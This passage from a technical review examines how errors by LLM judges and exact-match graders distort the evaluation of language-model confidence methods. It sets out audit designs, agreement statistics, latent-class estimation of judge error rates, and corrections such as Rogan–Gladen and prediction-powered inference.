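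The gap is sometimes smaller or reversed. For Llama on TriviaQA, perplexity scored 0.733 under ROUGE-L and 0.789 under the judge. Giving the models five example answers also brought the two graders' results closer for most methods, probably because the models then wrote answers in the same short format as the references.

Length still predicted errors under GPT-4o-mini's labels. In the tests with example answers, the average length of ten sampled answers had a mean AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, compared with 0.75 and 0.69 for Eigenscore. This seems to conflict with the poor results of the length baselines in the study by Santilli and colleagues. The prompts may explain the difference, since Santilli and colleagues asked for a single brief sentence, which leaves less room for length to vary. Wrong answers may also really be longer when the prompt doesn't ask for brevity, or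 GPT-4o-mini may have its own length bias. Separating these explanations would require trusted labels broken down by length.

### Choosing a grader to flatter a method

If the ranking of confidence methods depends on the grader, a researcher can make a favoured method look better by choosing the grader. Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how much this could help each of 14 methods. They counted how often each method ranked in the top three in their question-answering tests, using the average over several language-model judges as a reference, and then searched for the scoring function and settings that favoured it most.

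| Method | Top three, average over judges | Top three, most favourable grader |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Lowest token probability | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Length of the answer | 31.2% | 56.2% |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalized | 56.2% | 66.7% |
| TokenSAR | 6.2% | 6.2% |

Thirteen of the 14 methods gained. This can happen without dishonesty, because a researcher who tries several graders may believe the one that gives the expected result.

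Some of the disagreement between graders came from software defaults. ROUGE-2 and BLEU score an answer by matching its words against a reference answer. Widely used implementations return zero if either text has fewer than two words for ROUGE-2, or fewer than four for BLEU. Most of the reference answers had only one or two words, so these scores marked many correct answers wrong.

Ielanskyi and colleagues propose averaging over several judges so that results depend less on the choice of judge. The evaluator runs judges with different models, prompts and random samples, computes each method's AUROC under each judge, and reports the mean. With a single judge, the standard deviation of a method's AUROC reached 0.04, which corresponds to a margin of about eight percentage points. Using four judges halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. Judging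 for all the experiments cost about $40.

The halving is less informative than it looks because it follows from how Ielanskyi and colleagues estimated it. They drew judges at random, with replacement, from 14 sets of verdicts, and the standard deviation of an average of four such draws is half that of a single draw, whatever errors the judges have in common. Averaging makes the result depend less on which judge the evaluator chose, but the average of several shrunken AUROCs is still too low, and averaging can't remove a preference for one method that all the judges share.

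Disagreement between the judges also helped identify faulty questions. Ielanskyi and colleagues inspected the 15 TriviaQA questions on which the judges were most divided, and most had obvious problems. One asked who became prime minister of Canada "in November last year", and another consisted only of the words "A Tale of Two Cities?". A third asked what kodkods, margays and caracals are, and its stored answer was "(Wild) at".

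### Judges against exact checks

Ielanskyi and colleagues tested whether confidence methods are ranked correctly when judges label the answers. They used two tasks whose answers a program can check. BigCodeBench asks for Python code, which is run against unit tests. COLLIE asks for text that meets stated conditions, such as a required number of words. The judges came from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek families.

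On COLLIE, only the largest judge models, with a prompt adapted to the task, ranked the confidence methods in an order that correlated with the ranking from the exact check. An evaluator using any of the other judges would have learned little about which method was best.

The main cause was the reference text, a passage supplied with each COLLIE task that meets the task's conditions. A correct response can be about something else, but the standard prompt asked whether the response meant the same as the expected answer, so a judge that followed it would reject correct responses with a different meaning. The adapted prompt presented the passage as an example and asked whether the response was correct. Changing the prompt substantially affected the judges' accuracy, while changing their temperature had little effect.

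These results may not apply to every judge. Ielanskyi and colleagues left out reasoning models because of their cost, and such models would probably be better at counting words or tracing code. The problem with the prompt could still recur with any judge, because a more capable model may follow an unsuitable instruction more closely.

### How one error moves a Brier comparison

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it is the same for a model's raw confidence and an adjusted version that keeps that order. Evaluators often use the Brier score to choose between the two, and Feng and colleagues derive exactly how grading errors affect that score.

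Take one answer, to which rule 1 gives confidence p₁ and rule 2 gives p₂. Let Y be the true mark and s the grader's mark. Under the grader's mark, the difference between the two squared errors is

(p₁ − s)² − (p₂ − s)² = p₁² − p₂² − 2s(p₁ − p₂)

Under the true mark, it is p₁² − p₂² − 2Y(p₁ − p₂). Subtracting the second from the first leaves

shift = −2(p₁ − p₂)(s − Y)

The shift in the whole comparison is the average of this quantity over all answers. A negative value favours rule 1.

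For one correct answer in the study, the raw confidence was 1.00 and an adjusted rule gave 0.72, so their squared errors were 0 and 0.08. Exact match marked the answer wrong because the reference list did not contain its wording, which changed the squared errors to 1.00 and 0.52. This shifted the difference in squared error by 0.56 in favour of the adjusted rule, twice the 0.28 gap between the two confidences.

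Under the formula, a grading error has no effect on the comparison if both rules give the answer the same confidence. Otherwise, wrongly rejecting an answer helps the less confident rule, and wrongly accepting one helps the more confident rule. If a judge misgrades 5% of the answers and the rules' confidences never differ by more than 0.2, the errors shift the measured difference between the rules by at most 2 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.02. If the measured difference is larger than that, the rule that looks better would also be better on those answers under correct grading.

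Even constant judge error rates can reverse which confidence method has the better Brier score. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are correct, rule 1 gives every answer a confidence of 0.80, and rule 2 gives every answer 0.65. The true Brier scores are 0.160 for rule 1 and 0.183 for rule 2, so rule 1 is better. A strict judge that accepts 2% of wrong answers (a = 0.02) and rejects 20% of correct ones (b = 0.20) accepts only 64.4% of all answers. With its labels, the Brier scores are 0.254 and 0.229, so rule 2 looks better. The ECE ranking also reverses, because rule 1's ECE rises from 0 to 0.156 while rule 2's falls from 0.15 to 0.006. AUROC is 0.5 for both rules under either set of labels.

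### A choice that human labels reversed

Feng and colleagues ran a pilot study to see whether such reversals happen with real answers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and a compressed version of Qwen3-8B answered questions from three datasets and then stated a probability that each answer was correct. The researchers compared several rules for turning this information into a confidence:

- the stated probability itself, or raw confidence;
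- a constant, the same for every answer;
- a Platt map, which fits an S-shaped curve from confidence to the share of correct answers;
- an isotonic map, which fits a series of steps that never go down.

For Qwen, they also used confidence computed from token probabilities. They fitted the maps on 107 questions and used 48 others to choose the rule with the lowest Brier score for each combination of model and dataset. Both steps used only exact-match labels. The rule with the lowest score was a Platt or isotonic map in four of the six combinations and the constant in the other two. They fixed every prediction and choice before human annotators labelled the answers to 90 further questions. The annotators judged 141 answers correct or incorrect, and most of the rest were abstentions.

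On those 141 answers, the chosen rules scored 0.239 Brier points better than raw confidence under exact match, but 0.103 points worse under human labels (95% interval 0.033 to 0.166). The answers and confidences were the same in both comparisons.

Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones, so all 48 errors favoured less confident rules. The total shift was 0.342, which implies that the chosen rules gave these 48 answers an average of about 0.50 less confidence than the model had stated.

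The chosen rules would have worked badly in a system that shows an answer only when its confidence is at least 0.8. Per 100 answers, they would have withheld 57.4 more correct answers than raw confidence would have, but only 7.8 more wrong ones. At a threshold of 0.5, the figures were 28.4 and 2.8. The result at 0.9 was unclear because it depended on 19 answers with a raw confidence of exactly 0.9.

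Within the pooled data, raw confidence did better under human labels in five of the six combinations, but each combination had only 20 to 27 answers, and the 95% interval excluded zero in just one. In the sixth, DeepSeek on TriviaQA, the constant selected using exact match also did better than raw confidence under human labels.

A repeat on 255 new questions gave a weaker result. This time Feng and colleagues chose one rule for all the combinations, and choosing by exact match led to the isotonic map. On 144 test answers, the map was 0.121 better than raw confidence under exact match but 0.017 worse under human labels (interval −0.031 to 0.060). When abstentions were counted as failures, the map was 0.051 worse under human labels, and the interval was above zero. The direction was the same as in the pilot, but unless abstentions are counted as failures, the data do not rule out that the isotonic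 map was as good as raw confidence or better.

### What language-model judges chose

Exact-match grading caused the reversal in the pilot. Raw confidence looked best under the labels from every language-model judge that Feng and colleagues tested on the pooled pilot answers, as it did under the human labels. The pilot therefore shows that grading errors can change which method looks best, but not that a typical judge would have done so here.

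The judges were less reliable within subgroups. Feng and colleagues compared four rules in pairs on eight overlapping groups of answers, which gave 48 comparisons, and checked whether the judge's average error shifted each result towards or away from the human preference. When the judge chose from five grades, its error shifted the result away from the human preference in 29 comparisons with DeepSeek as the underlying model and in 21 with MiniMax M3.1 Flash. When the judge could give any score from 0 to 1, this happened in 20 comparisons with either model. When the judge only named the type of error and a fixed table set the score, it happened in 4.

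A judge's labels can shift a comparison away from the rule that human labels favor without changing which rule is chosen, because the shift may be too small. The choice did change in one subgroup, Qwen's TriviaQA answers, where labels from the five-grade judge based on DeepSeek led to the wrong choice in every run. That subgroup had only 20 answers, and the 48 comparisons share many of the same answers, so the counts describe these judges on this data and don't estimate how often judges mislead in general.

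On the new questions, the judges did no better than exact match. Under all three judges given only the reference list, the isotonic map scored better than raw confidence, although it was 0.017 worse under human labels. Strict errors are the likely reason, since about 90% of the labelled answers were correct and wrongly rejecting them favours a less confident rule. If the isotonic map gave the rejected answers 0.2 less confidence than the model had stated, wrongly rejecting about 4% of all answers would be enough to erase raw confidence's 0.017 lead.

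On the 134 new answers that every grader scored, raw confidence ranked above each of the three alternatives under human labels but below each of them under exact match. Judges that saw only the references corrected none of these reversals, while every judge that also received a prepared set of facts from outside the references corrected all three. An AI assistant had compiled the facts for two of the datasets without seeing the answers, and nobody had checked them. FactForm, the evidence-based grader from the same study, also ranked raw confidence first, but its designers had used these answers to develop it.

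In a third comparison, which was easier for the judges, Qwen3-8B rated its confidence in the 998 answers from the comparison of nine graders. Under human labels, the Platt map did slightly better than the isotonic map, with Brier scores of 0.208 and 0.210. The isotonic map did best under each of the three judges' labels and under FactForm's, so selecting a rule by those labels made the Brier score only 0.002 worse. Under exact match, the constant did best, but its Brier score on human labels was 0.042 worse than the best rule's.

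## Estimating a judge's error rates

An evaluator can estimate a and b from an audit set of answers that have both a judge's verdict and a trusted label, usually assigned by people. Lee, Zeng and colleagues calculate both rates this way. These estimates depend on how the evaluator chose the answers, how many there are and how often the labels are wrong. Without trusted labels, an evaluator can estimate the rates by comparing several judges, but only under strong assumptions.

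### Drawing the audit set

The audit can begin like the test for confidence-dependent error, but the evaluator groups answers by verdict as well as by confidence band before randomly sampling each group. Annotators should not see the judge's verdicts, because this may bias their labels towards agreement and make the judge look more accurate than it is.

The evaluator can sample accepted and rejected answers at different rates, as long as they record each answer's chance of selection and weight it by the inverse of that chance. Suppose a judge accepts 200 of 2,000 answers on a hard benchmark, and the evaluator audits half of the accepted answers and a tenth of the rejected ones. Each audited answer then gets a weight of 2 if the judge accepted it and 10 if the judge rejected it.

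| | Answers | Audited | Labelled correct | Labelled wrong | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepted | 200 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 2 |
| Judge rejected | 1,800 | 180 | 3 | 177 | 10 |

Each audited rejection stands for ten answers and each audited acceptance for two. With these weights, the judge accepted about 80 of 1,850 wrong answers (4%) and rejected about 30 of 150 correct ones (20%), so it is strict. Without weights, it would seem lenient, because it accepted 40 of the 217 wrong answers in the audit (18%) and rejected 3 of the 63 correct ones (5%). The same weighted calculation within each confidence band gives a(c) and b(c).

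Auditing only the accepted answers would have shown that 60% of them were correct, but it would not have been enough to calculate either of the judge's error rates. The false rejection rate depends on how many of the rejected answers were correct, and nobody would have checked those. The rate could be zero if none were correct, or 88% if half were. The false acceptance rate would also be unknown, because calculating it requires the total number of wrong answers, including those the judge rejected.

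Statisticians call this problem verification bias. Choi, Kuai and colleagues point out in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) that it also arises when reviewers mostly check low-confidence answers and so see too few of the confident errors. Without further assumptions, the accuracy of unchecked answers could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. In the example, the rejected answers make up 90% of the total, so if they go unchecked, overall accuracy could be anywhere from about 6% to 96%.

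How the labels are divided between groups of answers affects precision. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions with a known key, grouping the answers by stated confidence. With 200 labels split equally between the groups, the typical error in estimated accuracy was 4.6 percentage points. Dividing the labels in proportion to group size reduced it to 2.5 points, because most answers were in a few large groups. An equal split can still be better for comparing the judge's error rates between groups, since a proportional sample may contain very few answers from a small group.

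More elaborate audit designs may gain little over a uniform random audit. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, used a pilot audit to find the kinds of cases whose outcomes were hardest to predict, then sampled those more heavily. In simulations with 20,000 cases, the variance of their accuracy estimate was 7.6% above the theoretical minimum, compared with 7.7% for a uniform random audit. The advantage became clear only with far more cases.

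The evaluator should also fix the size of the audit in advance. Ordinary confidence intervals do not account for checking the results as labels arrive and stopping once the interval looks narrow enough. When Ameur and colleagues recalculated such an interval after every case, up to 3,000 cases, it contained the true success rate at every check in only 53.5% of simulated audits. A wider type of interval designed for continuous monitoring did so in 99.5%.

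An audit of one model's answers may not apply to another model. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of three judges that graded web-browsing agents. The judges accepted 84% to 88% of the successful attempts among the shortest third of all attempts, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. They would therefore reject a much larger share of an agent's successes if it took more steps. Fiedler recommends that evaluators who use one audit set for several models justify doing so and report the set's size.

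### Why kappa does not determine the error rates

Many published checks of a judge report only Cohen's kappa or the judge's agreement with human graders. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a median kappa of 0.78 across ten studies that reported it.

 

Chhikara, whose check used three annotators, likewise gave no error rates alongside the kappa of 0.82 on 100 responses.

Quite different judges can have that kappa. The table shows three invented judges that each make nine mistakes on 100 answers, of which 55 are correct.

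| Judge's mistakes | Agreement | Kappa | a | b | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 5 wrong answers, rejects 4 correct ones | 91% | 0.82 | 11% | 7% | 56% |
| Rejects 9 correct answers | 91% | 0.82 | 0% | 16% | 46% |
| Accepts 9 wrong answers | 91% | 0.81 | 20% | 0% | 64% |

The judges' measured accuracies differ by up to 18 percentage points, although their kappas are almost the same. Kappa also depends on the share of correct answers. If only 13 of the 100 answers are correct, a judge that makes two mistakes of each kind also has a kappa of 0.82, but it marks 2% of the wrong answers as correct (a) and 15% of the correct answers as wrong (b).

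*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) found similar differences between real judges. The study compared judges with human graders on nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions. Even judges that agreed with the humans on more than 90% of answers could give a model a score more than ten points from the humans' score.

Thakur and colleagues prefer a related statistic, Scott's pi. Kappa estimates chance agreement from each grader's own acceptance rate, so it partly adjusts away the leniency that the evaluator wants to detect. Scott's pi uses the average of the two acceptance rates instead. The difference is small when agreement is high, and for the three judges in the table, kappa and pi are equal to two decimal places. Neither statistic shows the direction of the errors. Two of the judges in the trivia study, JudgeLM 7B and Mistral 7B, had Scott's pi values of 0.65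 and 0.66. According to a simple model the researchers fitted to the verdicts, JudgeLM accepted about 6% of wrong answers and rejected 26% of correct ones, while Mistral accepted 26% and rejected 4%.

*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends choosing judges by balanced accuracy, which is equivalent to Youden's J and does not depend on the share of correct answers. That solves one of kappa's problems, but J still combines both kinds of error into a single number. Fiedler recommends reporting both rates and J, each with a confidence interval.

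### How many labels are enough

Suppose that in an audit of 100 answers, as in the first row of the table, the judge accepted 5 of the 45 wrong answers and rejected 4 of the 55 correct ones. The estimated false acceptance rate is 11%, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 24%. The estimated false rejection rate is 7%, with an interval of about 3% to 17%. These intervals are too wide to establish whether the judge is lenient or strict. Even if the judge had accepted none of the wrong answers, the interval for its false acceptance rate would extend to about 8%.

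Chhikara's sample probably contained far fewer than 55 correct answers, since the six models' measured accuracies ranged from 5% to 35%. A sample drawn evenly from the six models would include about 13 correct answers. If the judge rejected one of those 13, the interval for b would be about 1% to 33%.

The precision of a depends on the number of wrong answers in the audit, and the precision of b on the number of correct ones. These are typical 95% intervals for a rate of about 10%.

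| Wrong answers audited | Accepted by the judge | 95% interval for a |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 4.8% to 23.5% |
| 100 | 10 | 5.5% to 17.4% |
| 400 | 40 | 7.4% to 13.3% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 8.3% to 12.0% |

If half of a model's answers are correct, a simple random sample of 800 contains about 400 correct and 400 incorrect answers. If only 10% are correct, we need to label about 4,000 answers to find 400 correct ones.

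Auditing more of the accepted answers finds correct ones faster, but it does not make the estimate of b precise, because b depends on how many correct answers are among the rejected ones. In the weighted example, the 20% estimate rests on three correct answers found among 180 rejected ones. Sampling error in that count alone means b could be anywhere from about 8% to 42%, even with 280 labels in total.

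Splitting the audit by confidence band makes each estimate less precise. If an audit of 100 answers includes 45 wrong ones, four equal bands have only about 11 wrong answers each. Finer divisions need far more labels. Ameur and colleagues divided simulated cases into 48 groups by length, task type and tool use, and required at least five successes and five failures in a group before estimating the judge's error rates in it. With 600 labels, the groups that met this requirement covered only 21% of the cases to be evaluated. With 4,800 labels, they covered 80%.

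### Errors in the human labels

Human graders agree closely when the task is simple. In the trivia study, three people graded 1,200 answers and agreed with the majority label 98.5% of the time on average, although each person's own vote counted towards the majority. Agreement can be much lower on difficult cases, as Feng and colleagues found for answers that their graders disagreed on.

Even rare mistakes by human annotators can badly distort a judge's estimated error rates. Suppose a judge makes no mistakes on 1,000 answers, of which 900 are correct, and the annotators mislabel 2% of each kind. They label 18 correct answers wrong and 2 wrong answers correct. The judge accepted those 18 answers, so its false acceptance rate appears to be 16% (18 of the 116 answers labeled wrong). Its apparent false rejection rate is only 0.2%. On a hard benchmark, where most answers are wrong, annotator mistakes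 mainly inflate the false rejection rate instead.

If the annotators make the same mistakes as the judge, the judge's estimated error rates are too low. This can happen when both rely on the same faulty reference answer.

Some disagreements between a judge and human annotators come from the grading rules. Thakur and colleagues told their annotators to reject incomplete answers, such as "December" when the reference was "December 20". GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those the annotators considered incomplete. Under a more lenient rule, many of its false acceptances would be correct. The annotators and the judge therefore need the same written rules for borderline cases.

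A common way to reduce labelling errors is to have two people label each answer independently and a third settle their disagreements. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) uses labels produced this way. Evaluators sometimes also recheck the answers on which the judge and the humans disagree. If they recheck only those, the judge's estimated error rates can stay the same or fall but never rise, because mistakes that the judge and the humans share go uncorrected. Evaluators can avoid this bias by also rechecking a random sample of the agreements and weighting the results.

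### Three or more judges without true labels

An evaluator without trusted labels can sometimes estimate error rates from the pattern of agreement between judges. Hanada and Futami set out two methods for human annotators that apply equally to language-model judges. Both assume that each judge's error rates are constant and that the judges make mistakes independently. For example, if one judge accepts a wrong answer, another judge must be no more likely to accept it.

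With three or more judges, the evaluator can use the Dawid–Skene model, published in 1979. Let m be the unknown share of correct answers, and let judge j have error rates aⱼ and bⱼ. The probability that judges 1 and 2 accept an answer and judge 3 rejects it is

m(1 − b₁)(1 − b₂)b₃ + (1 − m)a₁a₂(1 − a₃)

The first term covers correct answers and the second covers wrong ones. Three judges can produce eight patterns of verdicts. The probabilities of these patterns add up to 1, so they give seven independent equations, the same as the number of unknowns (m and two error rates for each judge).

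The covariances between judges show how the equations can be solved. If the judges' mistakes are independent, their verdicts are correlated only because they are grading the same answers, and the covariance between judges j and k is

cⱼₖ = m(1 − m)JⱼJₖ

where Jⱼ = 1 − aⱼ − bⱼ. Combining the three covariances isolates one judge:

c₁₂c₁₃/c₂₃ = m(1 − m)J₁²

Separating m from J₁ requires one more equation: the average product of all three judges' deviations from their own acceptance rates equals m(1 − m)(1 − 2m)J₁J₂J₃.

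Suppose the covariances are c₁₂ = 0.1344, c₁₃ = 0.1152 and c₂₃ = 0.1008, and the three-way average is 0.0161. The equations give m(1 − m) = 0.24, so m is 0.4 or 0.6. If m is 0.4, J₁ is 0.8. If judge 1 accepts 42% of the answers, a₁ is 0.42 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.10, and b₁ is also 0.10.

The other solution, m = 0.6, fits the verdicts equally well but implies that every judge does worse than chance. The evaluator has to rule it out by assumption. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) does this by choosing the solution that agrees better with the majority vote.

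Evaluators usually fit the model with expectation–maximization. This algorithm uses the current error rates to estimate the probability that each answer is correct, uses those probabilities to update the rates, and repeats. It can settle on a solution that is not the best fit, so evaluators should run it from several starting points.

### Two judges and two confidence groups

The verdicts of two judges alone give only three independent equations, which is too few to solve for the five unknowns. The Hui–Walter method, published in 1980 for medical tests, gets more equations by applying two tests to two populations with different rates of disease. Hanada and Futami use low-confidence and high-confidence answers as the two populations.

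Let m₀ and m₁ be the true accuracies of the low-confidence and high-confidence groups. In each group g, the evaluator measures each judge's acceptance rate and the covariance between the judges:

acceptance rate of judge j = aⱼ + Jⱼm_g

covariance = J₁J₂m_g(1 − m_g)

This gives six equations in six unknowns, which are the two accuracies and four error rates. Judge j's acceptance rate differs between the groups by Jⱼ(m₁ − m₀). Dividing each group's covariance by the product of the two judges' differences removes J₁ and J₂, leaving two equations for m₀ and m₁. The error rates can then be calculated from the acceptance rates. The model's confidence need not be calibrated, but the two groups must differ in true accuracy.

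If the two groups' true accuracies differ only slightly, the estimates of the judges' error rates are unstable. Suppose the true accuracies are 0.40 and 0.45, and J is 0.8 for one judge. That judge's expected acceptance rate then differs by 0.04 between the groups. With 1,000 answers in each group, the standard error of that difference is about 0.02, so the observed difference could by chance be close to zero or to 0.08.

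The assumption of constant error rates is a more serious weakness, because the method groups answers by confidence, which may itself affect the judge's errors. Suppose two judges each accept 7% of wrong answers in the low-confidence group and 30% in the high-confidence group, and reject 2% of correct answers in either group. Their mistakes are otherwise independent, and true accuracy is 30% in the low-confidence group and 60% in the high-confidence group. Even with unlimited data, the method would give the following results.

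| | True value | Hui–Walter estimate |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate | 7% and 30% | 1% |
| False rejection rate | 2% | 13% |
| Accuracy at low confidence | 30% | 39% |
| Accuracy at high confidence | 60% | 81% |

Judges that are lenient towards confident answers look strict, and the model's high-confidence answers look much more accurate than they are. The six equations fit the data perfectly, so the evaluator could not detect these errors from the verdicts alone, but human labels from both confidence groups would reveal them.

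### Judges that fail on the same answers

The assumption that judges make mistakes independently is also doubtful. Suppose 400 of 1,000 answers are correct, and three judges share a factual error that leads all three to accept the same 120 wrong answers but make no other mistakes. They all accept the same 520 answers and reject the same 480, as perfect judges would if 520 answers were correct. The Dawid–Skene model would therefore estimate an accuracy of 52% and no judge errors, although the true accuracy is 40% and each judge's false acceptance rate is 20%.

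Real judges share many mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language-model judges with two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. The judges graded responses against separate criteria, such as the grammar of an essay, on seven sets of items that humans had rated on a scale. The paper took each decision model's 12 most confident errors from each set, 84 per model, and checked how often the language-model judges gave the same wrong rating.

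For a decision model called Jev, the judges repeated the error in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96.0%. The expected rate was 50.3%, based on how often each judge gave that wrong rating to other items with the same criterion and human label. For the second model, Perplexity's Decider, the observed rate was 86.5% and the expected rate was 47.9%. This baseline is close to the independence assumption of the Dawid–Skene model, which also predicts a judge's verdict from the true label alone.

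These were the most confident errors, so the figures overstate how often judges share mistakes in general. Across all of Jev's errors, the language-model judges repeated the wrong rating 19 to 34 percentage points more often than expected on six of the seven sets, and 9 points more often on the other. Some of the human labels may also be questionable. Among the items rated by several people, the raters disagreed on 62 of the 72 that Jev got confidently wrong. Rating an essay's grammar is less clear-cut than comparing a short answer with a reference, so the results may not carry over to judges that are given a reference.

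Still, the overlap is a reason not to treat agreement between judges as evidence that they are right. On all seven sets, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. Combining their verdicts did not reliably beat the most accurate single judge.

Ameur and colleagues simulated the effect of shared mistakes on estimates from three judges. As the dependence between the judges grew, the average error in estimated accuracy rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points. With human labels for a random 10% of cases, the average error stayed between 0.6 and 1.0 points. An evaluator can allow for some dependence by reporting a range of estimates, but cannot tell how much to allow for from the same three judges' verdicts. Ameur and colleagues therefore recommend a random human audit as the default, and a panel of judges to check how sensitive the results are.

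### What a second judge can show

Researchers often have a second judge regrade part of a test. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) did this in a study of 38 models on 60 graduate-level economics problems. Each problem had a verified answer and came in two versions, one with an irrelevant passage added. Grok 4.3 graded most of the responses, and Gemini 3.1 Pro regraded a sample. Both judges saw the verified answer.

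| | Gemini: correct | Gemini: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Grok: correct | 1,485 | 6 |
| Grok: incorrect | 56 | 1,087 |

The two judges, Grok and Gemini, agreed on 97.6% of the 2,634 responses, with a kappa of 0.95. The choice between them hardly changed the estimated effect of the irrelevant passage, which lowered accuracy on this sample by 15.0 percentage points under Grok's grading and 15.2 under Gemini's.

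Gemini and Grok disagreed on 62 responses. One of them must be wrong on each, so at least one judge made 31 or more mistakes. Gemini was more lenient, accepting 56 of these responses while Grok accepted the other six. But the counts don't show which judge was right. Grok rejected 3.6% of correct answers if Gemini was right every time, and Gemini accepted 4.9% of wrong ones if Grok was.

The second judge provides no information about mistakes that both judges made. If 100 of the 1,485 responses that both accepted were wrong, every number in the table would be the same, but each judge's false acceptance rate would be at least 8%.

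Two judges can give similar effects even if both are biased. If error rates are constant, judge errors multiply a difference in accuracy by J, so two judges with a J of 0.9 would agree while both understating the effect by 10%. Akimitsu also graded 7,434 responses with a fixed rule instead of a judge. The passage lowered accuracy by 21.0 points on those responses and by 10.3 points on the judged ones. Judge errors that shrink the effect would produce a difference in this direction, although Akimitsu considers it the opposite of what a lenient or confused judge would produce. Such errors are unlikely to explain the whole difference, since J would have to be about 0.5. The rule handled short answers that matched the key exactly, so the two sets of responses probably differed in other ways too.

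A small human audit could estimate the errors that comparing the two judges doesn't reveal. Annotators would label all 62 disagreements and a random sample from each of the two groups on which the judges agreed. If they found no wrong answers among 150 of the 1,485 responses that both judges accepted, the 95% upper limit would be about 2.5% of that group, or 37 responses. Wrong answers accepted by both judges would then make up no more than about 3% of all wrong answers.

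## Correcting measured accuracy for judge errors

Once an evaluator knows the judge's error rates a and b, correcting overall accuracy takes one line of algebra. Working out the margin of error is harder, because evaluators usually estimate these rates from an audit of a few hundred answers or fewer.

### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

Epidemiologists have the same problem with screening tests. A test misses some sick people and flags some healthy ones, so the share who test positive can differ from the share who are sick. Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to language-model judges, where correct answers correspond to sick people.

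Solving the constant-rate formula for measured accuracy, q = a + J·m, for the true accuracy m gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

corrected accuracy = (q − a)/J

Suppose 45% of 1,000 answers are correct and we use the lenient judge from the four-bin example, with a = 0.20, b = 0.02 and J = 0.78. The judge accepts 551 answers on average, so the corrected accuracy is (0.551 − 0.20)/0.78 = 0.45.

The corrected accuracy can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If the same judge accepted only 150 of 1,000 answers on a hard benchmark, the formula would give −0.06, which an evaluator would report as zero. The formula also requires J to be above zero.

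The margin of error depends on three estimated quantities. Raising q by 0.01 raises the corrected accuracy by 0.01/J. Raising a by 0.01 lowers it by 0.01 × (1 − m)/J, and raising b by 0.01 raises it by 0.01 × m/J. If the judge grades n answers and the audit contains k₀ wrong and k₁ correct ones, the variance is approximately

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − m)² × a(1 − a)/k₀ + m² × b(1 − b)/k₁] / J²

Dividing by J² makes the estimate very imprecise when the judge is poor.

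### Prediction-powered inference

In prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, the evaluator measures how much the judge overstates accuracy on the audit set and subtracts that amount from the measured accuracy of the other answers. PPI does not use a and b separately.

Suppose annotators mark 45 of 100 audited answers correct. The judge accepts 44 of those 45 and 11 of the 55 wrong answers, so it measures accuracy as 0.55 instead of 0.45, an overstatement of 0.10. If it accepts 551 of the 1,000 other answers, subtracting this error gives a corrected accuracy of 0.551 − 0.10 = 0.451. The Rogan–Gladen estimator gives the same figure here, but the two methods differ when the judge's acceptance rate in the audit is far from its rate on the other answers.

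To find the variance, count each false acceptance in the audit as +1, each false rejection as −1 and each correct verdict as 0. The average of these values is the amount to subtract. With k audited answers, the variance of the corrected accuracy is

q(1 − q)/n + [a(1 − m) + b·m − (q − m)²]/k

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive this formula and compare it with the one for Rogan–Gladen.

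Both methods need correct human labels and a judge that works the same way on the audited answers and the scored answers. Their variance formulas also assume the answers are independent. PPI requires the audited answers to be a random sample of the kind being scored, but it works regardless of why the judge makes mistakes. Rogan–Gladen allows the share of correct answers to differ between the two sets, as long as a and b are the same in both.

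### The margins in a worked case

In the example, the judge grades 1,000 answers and annotators label 100 more, of which 45 are correct. The 95% margins are 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

- Rogan–Gladen: (0.000247 + 0.000880 + 0.000088)/0.608 = 0.00200, for a margin of ±0.088.
- PPI: 0.000247 + 0.001088 = 0.00134, for a margin of ±0.072.
- The 100 human labels alone: 0.45 × 0.55/100 = 0.00248, for a margin of ±0.098.

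The uncorrected verdicts have a margin of only ±0.031, but they are centred on 0.551.

The small audit limits the precision of both corrections. Auditing 400 answers instead of 100 would reduce the margins of error to ±0.056 for Rogan–Gladen and ±0.045 for PPI. With only 100 audited, even unlimited judged answers would reduce them only to ±0.078 and ±0.065.

For small audits, Lee and colleagues recommend an adjusted interval. They add one success and one failure to each audit count, and about two of each to the judged set, then shift the centre slightly. With the counts above, the adjusted Rogan–Gladen interval runs from 0.35 to 0.54. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, using 1,000 judged answers and 200 audited ones. Their 95% interval contained the true value about 95% of the time across the full range of true accuracies. The uncorrected interval almost never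 contained it, except near the accuracy at which the two kinds of error cancel.

### How much weight to give the judge

All these estimates follow one pattern:

accuracy in the audit + λ × (judge's acceptance rate on the other answers − its acceptance rate in the audit)

The weight λ is 0 for human labels alone and 1 for PPI. Fiedler shows that it is 1/J for Rogan–Gladen, which therefore gives more weight to a worse judge. Dividing by J undoes the shrinkage that judge errors cause but also magnifies the noise.

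A refinement called PPI++ chooses the λ that minimizes the variance. With yes-or-no verdicts, the best value is n/(n + k) times F, the factor by which constant judge errors shrink AUROC. In the worked case, λ is 0.71. The variance is then

[m(1 − m)/k] × [1 − n/(n + k) × r²]

where r² is the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. The first factor is the variance of the human labels alone, so the second shows how much the judge helps.

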